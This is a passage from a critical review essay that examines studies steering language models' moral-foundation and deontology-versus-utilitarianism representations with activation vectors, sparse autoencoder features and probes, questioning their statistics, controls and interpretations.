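All 35 combinations of a base model and a foundation were separable, with distances ranging from 0.16 to 0.71 (Sanctity in Qwen2.5-7B). Across models, Authority had the highest median distance (0.39) and Loyalty the lowest (0.24). Since these models had received no post-training, the distinctions must come from training to predict ordinary text.

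"Separable" overstates some of these gaps. If both groups had bell-shaped scores of equal spread, a distance of 0.71 would mean that a random Sanctity post outscores a random social-norm post about 69% of the time. At a distance of 0.16, the figure would be about 55%, compared with 50% by chance. The vectors carry over to natural text, but the weaker ones could not be used to tell what an individual post is about.

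Each distance also comes from the best layer for that model and foundation, chosen from the layers where moral posts scored higher than social-norm posts. Layers often failed this condition. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, social-norm posts scored higher in a third of layers on average. The results therefore show only that, in all 35 cases, the foundation's vector works in at least one layer.

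Post-training affected each model family differently. Llama-3.1-8B's distance for Care rose by 0.35 and Mistral-7B's for Sanctity by 0.25, while Qwen2.5-7B's distances fell for all five foundations, by 0.09 to 0.34. Yu and colleagues made these comparisons at the layer where the base model did best. This favours the base model, because a layer picked for its high score will tend to score lower on any second measurement. The increases are therefore more convincing than the decreases. Post-training more clearly improved consistency, reducing the share of reversed layers from 33% to 4% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 25% to 3% in the 70B version.

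### What the sparse features contain

A dense vector may combine several things, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offer a way to separate them. For four of the models, Yu and colleagues used published SAEs at every fourth layer and ranked each feature by the cosine between its direction and the foundation's vector. They kept the ten highest-ranked features per foundation and layer. To find out what these features respond to, they ran 50,000 web documents through the model, collected the passages where each feature was most active, and had GPT-5.1 describe them. They told it to name a foundation only when the passages strongly supported one. Three psychologists and two computer science students then checked the descriptions and corrected about 8% of them.

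The paper's main example is that Care in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct splits into physical suffering and emotional distress. Feature 44965 at layer 23 supports the first part, as it responds to graphic accounts of suffering, such as a passage about maggots eating rabbits alive. For emotional distress, the text cites feature 90260 at layer 19, but the paper's table lists that feature under Authority and describes it as "Organizational management systems, methods, and processes". Another feature at the same layer, for traumatic tragedies and collective suffering, may be the intended one.

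The tables show other signs of error. Feature 44965 at layer 23 and feature 88535 at layer 27 are each listed for both the base and instruction-tuned Llama, with different descriptions. The two models' dictionaries come from separate projects and hold about 131,000 features each, so two matches by chance are very unlikely, and at least one table probably contains a mistake.

The descriptions that are presumably correct often name a topic but no value. For example, mentions of assistant professors count as Authority, low-calorie food as Care, and the strength of medical evidence as Fairness. This happens because the method ranks a feature high if its direction lies close to the vector, and text about institutions or health lies close to Authority or Care whether or not anyone is making a moral judgment. Loyalty has no high-confidence feature in any of the four models. Yu and colleagues plausibly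 attribute this to the small sample of documents, but they did not test a larger one.

### Features that miss what they should detect

Even a correct description of a feature covers only the texts that activate it, not the relevant texts that fail to. To measure this gap, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 passages that activate a feature and had it write ten similar ones. They call the share of new passages that also activate the feature its sensitivity.

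Most features did well. But among 1,347 features with near-perfect interpretability scores in a million-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. The quality of the new passages doesn't explain these failures. Human judges who didn't know where each passage came from rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of those that did activate it. These figures may understate how often features fail, because Tian and colleagues had to exclude 79% of the features in the million-feature dictionaries as too rare or too dependent on long context.

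One known cause is feature absorption. SAE training rewards using few features at a time, so the general feature "math" may not activate when a more specific feature such as "algebra" does. Similarly, a dictionary with features for cruelty and workplace bullying might represent a bullying case with only the bullying feature. A researcher who monitored only the cruelty feature would then miss the case.

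Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, in seven kinds of SAE. The same model can thus appear to have one broad Care feature or many narrow ones, depending on the size of the dictionary. This complicates comparisons between models. Yu and colleagues found that the features of the base Llama aligned best with Loyalty and Fairness, and those of the instruction-tuned version with Care and Sanctity. They attribute the difference to post-training, but the two dictionaries also differ in their training text and in the rule that decides which features are active. Separating these explanations would require dictionaries trained on both models with the same text and the same rule.

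### Steering a questionnaire

The causal experiment adds a foundation's vector to the activations and watches a questionnaire score. Activations are much longer in some models and layers than in others, so Yu and colleagues expressed the steering strength as a fraction $\rho$ of the average activation length $\bar{r}$ at that layer:

$$h' = h + \rho\,\bar{r}\,v_k.$$

If activations have an average length of 50, then $\rho = 0.1$ adds a vector of length 5. The researchers tried seven values from −0.20 to 0.20. At each value, the model rated the items of MFQ-2, a revised version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, on a five-point scale. The score is the expected rating, computed from the probabilities of the five options, so the model did not write any text.

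In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score rose almost linearly with $\rho$ (a straight line accounted for at least 90% of its variation). In the 11 models tested, accuracy on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, never fell by more than 2.25 percentage points within this range.

The count of 68 sounds stronger than it is. For each combination, they searched the layers for one with a rising, nearly straight response, so a success requires only that such a layer exists. And small pushes produce straight lines almost automatically. If the score $S$ is a smooth function of the activation, then

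$$S(h + \rho\,\bar{r}\,v) \approx S(h) + \rho\,\bar{r}\,\big(v \cdot \nabla S\big),$$

whatever $v$ happens to be. A random vector would also give a nearly straight line if the pushes were small enough, and at any one layer it would have an even chance of sloping upward. Running random vectors through the same search over layers would show how many of the 68 to expect without any moral content.

The size of the effect is more informative, and it varies widely. Post-training raised the slope from 0.41 to 1.42 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.13 to 2.62 in Mistral-7B. Both Mistral slopes count among the 68, but at the highest strength, a slope of 2.62 moves the score by about half a point on the five-point scale, while a slope of 0.13 moves it by less than 0.03. In the Qwen2.5 models, post-training instead made steering two to four times weaker.

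Both exceptions, Care and Authority, occurred in the instruction-tuned Qwen3-30B. Before any steering, that model scored 26% on the knowledge exam, compared with 25% for guessing among four options and 76% for its base version. Reading answers from next-token probabilities evidently did not work for this model. Its other three foundations still passed the test for a straight line, which is another reason not to rely on that test.

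Yu and colleagues also steered with the ten SAE features closest to each dense vector, which produced a steeper response than the vector itself in 17 of 20 cases. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the advantage was clearest for Authority and Loyalty, where the dense vectors had little effect. Yu and colleagues suggest that post-training had hidden these foundations in the social-norm direction, and that sparse features recover them. A simpler possibility is that ten features together push harder than one vector. At $\rho = -0.20$, Llama lost 3.4 points on the knowledge exam under feature steering, compared with 0.6 under vector steering. An earlier version of the paper steered with one feature at a time, and in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the vector was then about twice as effective for Care (a slope of 0.864 against 0.439).

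The success with Loyalty is also odd because none of the high-confidence features in that model was related to Loyalty. Features can apparently raise a foundation's score without having the corresponding meaning, at least judging by the texts that activate them.

### What happened to the other foundations

For steerable pluralism, it matters whether the Care vector raises only the Care score or raises every foundation's score. Yu and colleagues scored only the matching foundation in each run, and neither the main text nor the appendices report how far steering toward Care moved Fairness, Loyalty, Authority or Sanctity. A vector that made the model agree more readily with any statement could therefore have produced the same result. The angles between the vectors give some reason to expect spillover to other foundations, but determining how much occurred would require measuring it.

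The closest thing to a measurement is in an appendix on other questionnaires. The researchers built a vector from Authority to Care, with positive strength pushing toward Care, and administered a questionnaire on Schwartz's basic values. Moral psychology predicts that this vector should raise universalism and benevolence and lower tradition and conformity. The change had the predicted sign in 76% of 84 cases. These cases overlap, because two of the six outcomes are broader averages that include the others. The scoring also subtracts a model's average rating, so when some values rise, others must fall.

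They read these shifts as validation, because the same values go together in people. But the shifts are also spillover, since a user who asked for more care and less deference to authority would also get less attachment to tradition. On a single question about political views, the model became more liberal, as predicted, in only 4 of 14 cases. It did not move in 4 and became more conservative in 6. This fits poorly with the main text, which presents the experiment as recovering the known link between conservatism and the foundations that bind groups together.

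When a developer steers one moral foundation, the others should move about as much as they do in the people the model is supposed to represent, so zero spillover is not the right goal. *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) uses a Norwegian survey of 1,282 people as its human reference. In that survey, the scores for loyalty, authority and purity correlate at 0.64 to 0.67 with one another, and care correlates with fairness at 0.61. Someone who cares a lot about authority usually cares about loyalty too, so a vector that raised authority without changing loyalty would produce a fairly rare kind of person. Checking that the other foundations move by the right amount requires scoring all five.

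Anthropic had already found unintended effects in a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Evaluating Feature Steering* (October 2024), its researchers steered the model with 29 SAE features related to social bias and measured the results on a benchmark of stereotypes. They found a moderate range of strengths in which steering changed the answers without much harm to general ability. But some features also changed biases they were not supposed to affect, which the researchers detected by scoring several kinds of bias for each feature. The texts that activated a feature also did not reliably predict the effect of amplifying it. Other features, including one for neutrality and one for presenting multiple perspectives, reduced bias fairly broadly.

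### Whether a questionnaire score says anything about free text

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they steered a questionnaire-style task and did not comprehensively measure side effects that would matter in use, such as changes in refusals or toxicity. In a questionnaire, the model gives one number about an abstract statement. When a person consults it about a sick parent or an unfair boss, it writes several paragraphs, and the value has to affect which considerations it raises and how it weighs them. Reblitz-Richardson's uncontrolled experiment with free text suggests only that steering effects can possibly transfer to such answers.

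It is also unclear whether questionnaires measure anything stable in models. Andersen and Dichas gave the Norwegian questionnaire to six open-weight models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, including control items with an obvious intended answer. Three models failed the control items, but their flat, middle-of-the-scale answers looked close to human on average, so the problem would have been missed without those items. A fourth model, Qwen3-8B, passed 99% of the time with the normal scale but 30% of the time when the researchers reversed the numbering, as though it were responding to the position of the digits and ignoring their labels. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports that the same models can show different moral profiles when the questionnaire is in a different language. For example, sanctity rises noticeably in Hindi.

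Andersen and Dichas also tried steering, with both prompts and activations. Prompts that described a person who prizes care and fairness, or one who prizes loyalty, authority and purity, moved the scores of the three attentive models strongly in the expected directions. Activation steering, with a vector from a single pair of prompts at a fixed middle layer, flattened the profile of scores without raising the scores for individual foundations. This vector is much cruder than one from hundreds of vignettes, so the result does not contradict Yu and colleagues, but it does show that a vector can change a questionnaire score by making the model less responsive to the items. The larger study could easily have included control items and a reversed scale.

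Earlier work with prompts suggests that a model's questionnaire scores can be a misleading guide to its behaviour. In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) searched for prompts that made a version of GPT-3 score highest on one foundation relative to the other four. A chosen prompt could also raise other foundations, as long as its target came out highest. They then used the prompts in a dialogue where someone asks the model to donate to the charity Save the Children. The model gave 39% less under the prompt for care than under the prompt for loyalty, though anyone who had seen only the questionnaire scores would probably have predicted the opposite. Each foundation had one prompt, run 20 times, so the difference may be due as much to the prompt's wording as to the foundation, which would also make it hard to infer behaviour from a score.

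### Virtue minus vice

The meaning of a "Care vector" depends on what is subtracted to make it. In *The Straight and Narrow*, Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) computed the vector $V_f$ for each foundation $f$ as the mean activation for sentences about virtue minus the mean for sentences about vice. The sentences come in pairs that share an opening. In one pair, set at an animal shelter, the narrator shows either compassion by volunteering or apathy by ignoring the animals. The resulting Care vector points from callousness to kindness, while the Care vector from Yu and colleagues points from social awkwardness to cruelty, so there is no reason to expect them to have the same effect.

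Hu and colleagues worked with the Llama-3.1 family in English and Chinese. A single ten-class probe (five foundations, each as virtue or vice) reached 65.6% accuracy at layer 17, compared with about 10% by chance. They built each ending around a word from a moral dictionary, so the wording objection applies fully.

Testing probes across languages partly addresses this problem, since an English probe cannot rely on English spelling on Chinese text. Hu and colleagues found that accuracy depended heavily on the direction of transfer. For care, probes trained on Chinese and tested on English did about 28 points better than probes trained on English and tested on Chinese. For the virtue side of sanctity, the English-trained probes did 30 points better. Hu and colleagues attribute the care result to the breadth of the Confucian ideal of *ren* (benevolence), which would include English "care" as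 a special case. The difference in accuracy is weak evidence for that explanation. The two languages used separate dictionaries, so the Chinese sentences may have been more varied, and a probe trained on varied examples usually transfers better.

They put the vectors to use in a safety system called Adaptive Moral Fusion. The ten-way probe estimates the probability $P_f$ that a request falls under the vice side of foundation $f$, and the system adds each vector in proportion to the excess over a threshold $\tau$:

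$$h' = h + \sum_f \lambda\,\max(0,\,P_f - \tau)\,V_f.$$

With $\tau = 0.3$ and $\lambda = 10$, a request that scores 0.5 for care-vice and 0.2 for everything else would receive only the Care vector, at strength 2. Scaling the strength to the score helps avoid the overshooting that a fixed strength can cause. Hu and colleagues report fewer successful attacks on the model's safeguards and fewer refusals of harmless requests.

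This is useful for safety but falls short of pluralism. Every vector points toward virtue, so the system improves the model's behavior on whichever foundation is under threat. People with different moral outlooks mostly agree that compassion is better than apathy and loyalty is better than betrayal, but they disagree about which should take priority when a friend asks them to cover up a wrong. A vector that contrasts virtue with vice within one foundation contains no information about that priority.

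### Do separate directions support moral pluralism?

In moral psychology, pluralism is the view that people have several distinct kinds of moral concern. Its main rival, Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray's Theory of Dyadic Morality, holds that people judge an act wrong to the extent that they perceive it as harming someone. On this view, even people disgusted by a harmless sacrilege sense that it hurts somebody or something. Yu and colleagues argue that the separate directions in language models provide computational support for pluralism, since a model trained on human text could have reduced morality to one axis of harm and did not.

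The inference is weak because the harm theory does not predict a single direction. The theory is about why desecrating a grave and stabbing a stranger both seem wrong, and it is consistent with people easily telling the two apart. Under either theory, a model that sorts texts by topic would have separate directions for graves and stabbings. The way the vignettes were generated also helps separate the foundations. For example, the instructions for generating items about emotional harm ruled out physical harm, authority figures and conflicts between groups. The Reddit posts are independent evidence that the distinctions exist in natural text, but again only as distinctions of subject matter.

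The appendices also complicate the pluralist reading. When Yu and colleagues compared the foundations with one another, Loyalty and Authority were nearly identical in all 14 models. Fairness was usually close to both, while Care and Sanctity were distinct. This pattern suggests more than one axis but fewer than five, and it does not match the theory's grouping, which puts Fairness with Care. Yu and colleagues caution that the pattern does not directly test the theory as an account of human morality and more likely reflects training that rewards compliance. That caution seems right, and it should apply equally to the separations that favour pluralism.

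A better test would intervene on the judgment itself by removing the harm direction from a model's activations and checking whether the model still condemns a harmless sacrilege. If the condemnation survived while judgments of cruelty weakened, the model would be using at least two kinds of moral consideration. If both weakened, the harm theory would describe the model better. Either result would still be about a system that learned from what people write. People often justify a judgment in terms of harm after making it on other grounds, or cite a principle when someone's suffering moved them. A model trained on these justifications could reproduce their structure without sharing the psychology behind them.

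## Steering between duty-based and consequence-based reasoning

A deontologist and a utilitarian can give the same advice for different reasons. Someone who asks a model for a duty-based answer therefore wants its reasons to concern duties and its verdict to follow from those reasons.

Tlaie (2024), in *Exploring and steering the moral compass of Large Language Models*, made an early attempt to control the reasons behind a model's moral decisions. The method, SARA (Similarity-based Activation steering with Repulsion and Attraction), uses two prompts, one stating that only duties matter in a moral decision and the other that only consequences do. To steer toward duty, SARA measures how similar the model's activations on a question are to its activations on each prompt. It then rescales the question's activations by the difference between the two similarities, an adjustment that activation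 addition does not make.

Tlaie tried SARA on Gemma-2B with a single dilemma, whether to report or protect a parent who has committed a crime. Two stronger language models sorted the answers by ethical school. Steering moved the answers toward the intended school, more clearly when applied to early or late layers than to middle ones. In the published examples, the advice was always to report the parent, and only the arguments changed. *Introducing SARA*, a post explaining the method, presents this as what SARA is good for. But the utilitarian-steered answer in that post is based on human rights and accountability. It mentions consequences only in the phrase "legal consequences" and doesn't discuss anyone's well-being, so at most its vocabulary is utilitarian.

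### Locating the point where the frameworks branch

Each layer of a transformer has two parts. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network with thousands of units then processes the result at each position. In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) looked for layers where the same heads serve both duty-based and consequence-based reasoning but pass their output to different units for each. They call this a branch point, and they expected that blocking one branch would favour the other kind of reasoning while disturbing little else.

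To find the heads, they used the deontology and utilitarianism tasks from ETHICS, the benchmark Xu and colleagues used to train their probes, but added the name of the theory to each question. They fitted a linear probe to each head's output and kept the heads whose probe predictions correlated with the correct answers above a threshold. A head is shared if it passes this threshold on both tasks. Passing shows only that a head's output predicts the benchmark's answers.

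They chose the feed-forward units by a word. A transformer's output layer has a vector for each token, and a token becomes more probable as the final activation aligns with its vector. For deontology, Yuan and colleagues took the vector for the first token of "deontology" and selected the units whose input weights aligned with it most. They did the same with "utilitarianism". At a given layer, let $A_U$ and $A_D$ be the heads they selected for the two theories, and $F_U$ and $F_D$ the units. The layer contains a branch point when

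$$A_U\cap A_D\neq\varnothing \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{|F_U\cap F_D|}{|F_U\cup F_D|}<\tau .$$

The fraction is 0 when the two sets of units have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical.

This search is less selective than it sounds. Yuan and colleagues set $\tau$ to 1, so a layer failed the second condition only if both words picked out exactly the same units. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, 25 of the 32 layers had branch points. The two sets of units also overlap about as much as chance predicts. In that model, each word picks out roughly 30% of a layer's units on average, and about 10% of the units belong to both sets. Two unrelated sets of that size would share 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the layer's units. The "deontological" units may just be units that align with one word and not with another. Repeating the procedure with two words unrelated to ethics would show how much of the later results depends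 on morality.

### Switching one branch off

Suppose a user wants utilitarian reasoning. At each branch point, the method works out what the feed-forward units would have computed without the shared heads, and uses those values in the units that belong only to deontology:

$$m_r \leftarrow \tilde m_r \quad\text{for every unit } r \text{ in } F_D\setminus F_U.$$

Here $m_r$ is the unit's normal value and $\tilde m_r$ is its value without the shared heads. The gated units still receive information from the other heads, and all other units keep their normal values. On average, gating changes 15% to 26% of a layer's units, depending on the model and the theory.

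The test set consisted of 495 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, in summaries by GPT-4o mini. The model had to give a verdict, "Morally Acceptable" or "Morally Unacceptable", and then a one-sentence reason that began "From a" and named one of the two theories. Yuan and colleagues stopped at the words "From a" and compared the probabilities of the two possible continuations:

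$$U = \frac{p_{\text{uti}}}{p_{\text{uti}}+p_{\text{deo}}}.$$

If "utilitarianism" has probability 0.6 and "deontology" 0.2, the utilitarian share $U$ is 0.75. The table gives the average share over the test dilemmas.

| Model | No steering | Deontology gated | Utilitarianism gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 62.5% | 83.5% | 19.6% |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 80.9% | 61.0% | 15.5% |
| Yi-1.5-6B-Chat | 58.1% | 89.1% | 15.8% |

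Five of the six changes go in the intended direction. The exception is Vicuna, where gating deontology lowered the utilitarian share by 20 points. This is the opposite of the intended effect, though Yuan and colleagues call it a "milder response". All three models are small and date from 2023 or 2024, and Vicuna is a further-trained Llama 2, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated models would be.

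Gating also had a weaker effect than prompting. When the prompt put all the weight on one theory, Llama's utilitarian share came within 0.03 points of 100% or 0%. The case for gating therefore has to rest on what it reveals about the model's internals, but the choice of units weakens that evidence. Yuan and colleagues selected units by their alignment with two words and then measured the probability of the same two words, so an intervention that affected only which word the model chose could produce every result in the table.

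### From a switch to a dial

For intermediate settings, Yuan and colleagues needed directions in the residual stream. They ran each model on up to 14,167 other Reddit dilemmas, once with deontology gated and once with utilitarianism gated, and recorded the average activation at each branch-point layer. They then applied Common Spatial Patterns, a method from the analysis of brain recordings that looks for directions along which one set of data varies much more than another. If $S_U$ and $S_D$ are the covariance matrices of the two sets, the method maximises

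$$\frac{w^\top S_U\, w}{w^\top S_D\, w},$$

the variance along $w$ in the utilitarian runs divided by the variance along $w$ in the deontological runs. The direction with the highest ratio becomes $u$ and the one with the lowest becomes $d$. For example, if activations had only two entries that varied independently, with variances 4 and 1 in the utilitarian runs and 1 and 3 in the deontological runs, the ratios would be 4 and 1/3. The first entry would give $u$ and the second $d$.

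Unlike the difference of means, Common Spatial Patterns does not use where the centres of the two sets lie. It first subtracts each set's mean, then finds directions along which the sets differ in spread. The variance ratio is the same for $w$ and $-w$, so the variances alone cannot determine which end of the direction counts as more utilitarian.

The last step, Dual Logit Calibration, sets the balance. A user chooses weights $\alpha_U$ and $\alpha_D$ that add up to 1. The method treats the projections $k\,u\cdot h$ and $k\,d\cdot h$ as the scores of the two theories, with $k$ a scaling constant, and requires that a softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, return exactly the chosen weights. Dividing one probability by the other leaves a single condition on the new activation $h'$:

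$$k\,(d-u)\cdot h' = \log\frac{\alpha_D}{\alpha_U}.$$

Write $a = d-u$. Any change to $h$ at right angles to $a$ leaves the left side as it was, so the smallest change that satisfies the condition lies along $a$ itself:

$$\Delta h = \frac{k^{-1}\log(\alpha_D/\alpha_U) - a\cdot h}{\lVert a\rVert^2}\,a .$$

Take $k = 1$, weights of 0.8 for deontology and 0.2 for utilitarianism, $a\cdot h = 0.2$ and $\lVert a\rVert^2 = 2$, which is the value when $u$ and $d$ have length 1 and stand at right angles. The logarithm of 0.8/0.2 is 1.386, so

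$$\Delta h = \frac{1.386-0.2}{2}\,a \approx 0.59\,a .$$

After the update, $a\cdot h'$ equals 0.2 + 0.593 × 2 = 1.386, as required. If $a\cdot h$ had already been 1.5, the update would have been about −0.06$a$, lowering the value slightly to 1.386. Dual Logit Calibration therefore avoids the overshooting of fixed-strength steering.

However, the method overwrites whatever the model had computed along $a$, so $a\cdot h'$ has the same value at every token of every dilemma. With equal weights, the logarithm is 0 and the update deletes the component along $a$. A person who leans toward duty may still care more about promises in a dilemma about a friend than in one about a tax form, but the method removes any such variation along $a$.

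### How closely the answers followed the weights

The formula guarantees the projections, but not that the model's answers will follow them. Yuan and colleagues tried settings from 0% to 100% utilitarian in ten-point steps and compared each with the average utilitarian share in the model's answers. The mean gap was about 2.2 percentage points for Llama, 4.7 for Vicuna and 8.6 for Yi. On Vicuna, the update alone could not separate weights above one half from those below it, so the researchers gated the less-favoured theory first. The 4.7 figure is for gating and the update combined.

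The utilitarian share matched the chosen weight less closely in other tests. On a second set of everyday dilemmas, a weight of 50% gave Llama a utilitarian share of 53.5%, but a weight of 40% gave only 22.7%. Yuan and colleagues found a similar drop when they replaced deontology with justice.

The baselines did worse on the main test, with a mean gap of about 15 points for Llama when the prompt stated the weights. But that prompt also told the model to decide close cases in favour of the theory with more weight. Llama mostly did this. Its utilitarian share was 91% when utilitarianism had a weight of 70%, and 3% when it had a weight of 30%. The evaluation counts this as error, although the instruction can sensibly be read this way.

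An average utilitarian share of 20% more likely means that a fifth of the answers are utilitarian and the rest deontological than that every answer leans slightly toward utilitarianism. At weights of 20% and below, the median share was close to zero, so most dilemmas got an almost purely deontological label while a minority pulled up the mean. The weights therefore control how often the model names each theory, and a weight of 50% does not produce an answer that balances duties against consequences. Yuan and colleagues also discarded responses that discussed both theories, which would have excluded any such answer.

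One of their ablations is hard to reconcile with the idea that $u$ and $d$ represent the theories. In it, they extracted directions from runs where the prompt asked the model to judge according to a named theory. Such a direct request should evoke deontology at least as well as gating does, but with these directions Llama's utilitarian share was still about 50% at a weight of zero.

The best evidence that the labels are meaningful comes from a human evaluation. Yuan and colleagues took 100 answers each from steered versions of Llama and Vicuna and asked English speakers in Britain and the United States whether each answer's justification matched the theory it named. The annotators judged 81% of Llama's answers and 85% of Vicuna's to be consistent. But they saw the label and only had to accept or reject it, which is easier than identifying the theory from the justification. Yuan and colleagues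 also did not compare these results with unsteered answers.

### Separating the framing from the verdict

A vector meant to capture duty-based reasoning might capture disapproval instead, since moral rules often forbid things. To separate the two, Shi used a 2×2 design in *Rule vs. Consequence* (October 2026) that varied whether a question framed the judgment by a rule or by consequences, and whether the correct answer was "acceptable" or "unacceptable". For example, one question is whether, given the rule that people should care about others, Caden may hug someone having a panic attack. Another is whether, considering the likely effects, an accountant may take money from his company and hide the loss. The training set had 180 examples of each of the four combinations, with scenarios from ETHICS and two other collections.

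Shi avoids calling the two framings "deontological" and "utilitarian". Shi writes that a model whose activations separate them has "distinguished two ways of being asked, not adopted a moral theory".

Shi trained two linear probes, one for the framing and one for the verdict, on each of three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1 and Mistral), and used each probe's weights as a direction. In Qwen, scores along the framing direction correlated at 0.90 with the framing and 0.03 with the verdict. Scores along the verdict direction correlated at 0.86 with the verdict and 0.02 with the framing. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.03 with each other. Results were similar in the other two models.

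Both probes are accurate and their scores are almost unrelated, which rules out the idea that models place both distinctions on one scale of strictness. The near-zero correlations are less striking than they look because framing and verdict are unrelated in the balanced data, so any two probes that recovered their labels well would have nearly uncorrelated scores.

Another test of independence measured how much the effect of adding the two directions depended on their order. Order made less difference than it did for most random pairs of directions, at the 8th percentile of 100 pairs. The paper reports this as $p < 0.0001$, but the 8th percentile of a random baseline corresponds to a one-sided $p$-value of about 0.08.

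### What the framing probe reads

On ordinary test items the framing probe was right every time. So was a classifier that only counted words, because nearly all the questions came from a few templates. Shi therefore wrote 32 new items with different phrasings:

| Method | Accuracy on new phrasings |
|---|---|
| Hand-written keyword detector | 0.750 |
| Activation probe | 0.594 |
| Classifier on single words | 0.500 |
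| Classifier on word pairs | 0.438 |

The probe got 19 of the 32 items right, and the keyword detector got 24. Guessing by coin toss would get at least 19 right about 19% of the time. The probe beat the stronger of the two trained word classifiers by 0.094, or three items. The paper gives this margin as 0.156, which is actually the margin over the weaker classifier.

The other generalisation test supports the same conclusion. Shi trained the probe on scenarios from three sources and tested it on the fourth, holding out each source in turn. Accuracy was at least 90% on three of the held-out sources but 52% on the ETHICS deontology items. In those items both framings open with "Given that" followed by an excuse, so the probe failed where the most obvious difference in wording was absent. The source of a scenario also partly predicted its framing.

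This matters because models respond to single words as well as to the content of rules. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) found that models more often judge a sentence to express an obligation when it contains words such as "must" or "ought to". Shi acknowledges that the keyword detector did better and claims only that the models are sensitive to the style of a moral question.

### What steering did to the verdicts

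A direction that mainly reflects wording could still change a model's judgments. Shi measured this by the log-odds of approval, which compare the probabilities of "acceptable" and "yes" with those of "unacceptable" and "no":

$$\mathrm{LD}=\log\frac{P(\text{acceptable})+P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{unacceptable})+P(\text{no})}.$$

In Qwen, adding the framing direction at layer 10 raised this value by 2.03 on rule-framed items whose correct answer was "acceptable", which multiplies the odds of approval by about 7.6. Cohen's $d$, here the mean shift divided by its standard deviation, was 1.03. Subtracting the direction on consequence-framed items lowered the value by 0.64 where the correct answer was "acceptable" ($d$ = 0.40) and by 1.38 where it was "unacceptable" ($d$ = 1.14).

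The largest effect, a rise of 2.88 with a $d$ of 1.66, occurred on rule-framed items whose correct answer was "unacceptable", so the intervention pushed the model toward the wrong answer. Shi notes that adding the direction raised approval in all four groups and attributes this to a bias from training. A user who wanted to change the model's reasoning would in practice get a more permissive model.

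The paper's tables give conflicting results for this effect. The results above include a rise of 2.03 for rule-framed, acceptable items at layer 10, but a layer-by-layer table for the same model, layer and strength shows a fall of 1.08. The vector's direction is also unclear. According to one passage, adding it steers the model toward consequence-based reasoning, but the discussion attributes the rise in approval to a learned link between *rule* framing and permissive answers. The sizes of the shifts are therefore more trustworthy than any account of their direction.

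Random directions also had a substantial effect. At a lower strength, the framing direction changed the log-odds by 1.72 on average, while two random directions of the same length changed them by 0.78 and 0.64. Removing the framing and verdict directions from the activations had almost no selective effect, so the model does not depend on either one for its judgments.

One test uses ten conflict pairs, each consisting of two framings of the same scenario with opposite correct answers. In one pair, a doctor has a single dose of a rare medicine, and both a 10-year-old and a 70-year-old who was first on the waiting list need it. The question is whether the doctor may give it to the older patient. The correct answer is "acceptable" when the framing includes a first-come-first-served rule, and "unacceptable" when it includes the fact that the child would gain about 60 more years of life.

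Adding the framing direction raised accuracy on the rule-framed questions from 4 out of 10 to 7 out of 10. It changed no answers on the consequence-framed questions, where accuracy stayed at 8 out of 10. Shi argues that a general push toward approval would have flipped answers in both groups. But the direction did affect the consequence-framed questions, raising their log-odds by 2.61 on average. Shi says the model was too confident on those questions for this to change its answers, but then a general push toward approval would not have changed them either. If most of the rule-framed questions had "acceptable" as their correct answer, as in the example, a general push would also have corrected some of them. With ten questions per framing, the 95% interval around the accuracy of 0.7 is roughly 0.4 to 0.9, too wide to choose between these explanations.

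### Names, approval and reasons

Yuan and colleagues measured which theory a model names, and Shi measured how readily it approves. A model could score perfectly on the first measure by changing only the theory it names in its answer, and its approval could rise without any reasoning.

In the format that Yuan and colleagues used, the model gives its verdict before it names a theory. Steering acts at every step, so it could also change the verdict, but they measured only which theory the model named. There is evidence that reasons are less informative when models give them after deciding. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models 640 trolley dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save, and varied whether the models explained themselves before or after deciding. On a scale from −1 (only deontological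 reasons) to 1 (only consequentialist ones), explanations averaged 0.05 when given before the decision and 0.23 when given after. Reasons given before the decision also correlated more strongly with the models' tendency to save the larger group. When a model names a theory after its verdict, the name may therefore reveal little about how the model reached that verdict.

One of Yuan and colleagues' supplementary tests does not use the names of the two theories. It asked Llama whether (A) never violating individual rights or duties or (B) maximising overall welfare should take priority in general. Llama chose B 73% of the time at a utilitarian weight of 70%, and 23% of the time at a weight of 30%. This is the strongest sign that their directions affect more than those two words, but the test was a single abstract question with no dilemma to judge, and duty was always option A.

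Fixed answer letters are a concern in such tests. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors from lettered questions about social norms and then reassigned the letters. In all five reassignments, the vector favoured the original letter more than the original meaning, though on another dataset of social and moral judgments it favoured the meaning overall. Yuan and colleagues did not build their directions from lettered questions, so this exact mistake cannot explain their result, but swapping A and B would have ruled out a simple preference for one letter. Shi avoided the problem by scoring words instead of letters.

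Shi tested more directly whether a model's position along the framing direction predicted the style of reasoning it chose on neutral prompts. The correlation was −0.06 ($p$ = 0.79). These figures imply a sample of only about 25 prompts, so the test could have missed a moderate link, but nothing in the data suggests one.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) draws on Haas and colleagues' distinction between moral performance (giving acceptable answers) and moral competence (giving them for morally appropriate reasons). Even fluent moral argument is poor evidence of competence. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that some of the 13 models it tested gave justifications that did not fit the actions they chose.

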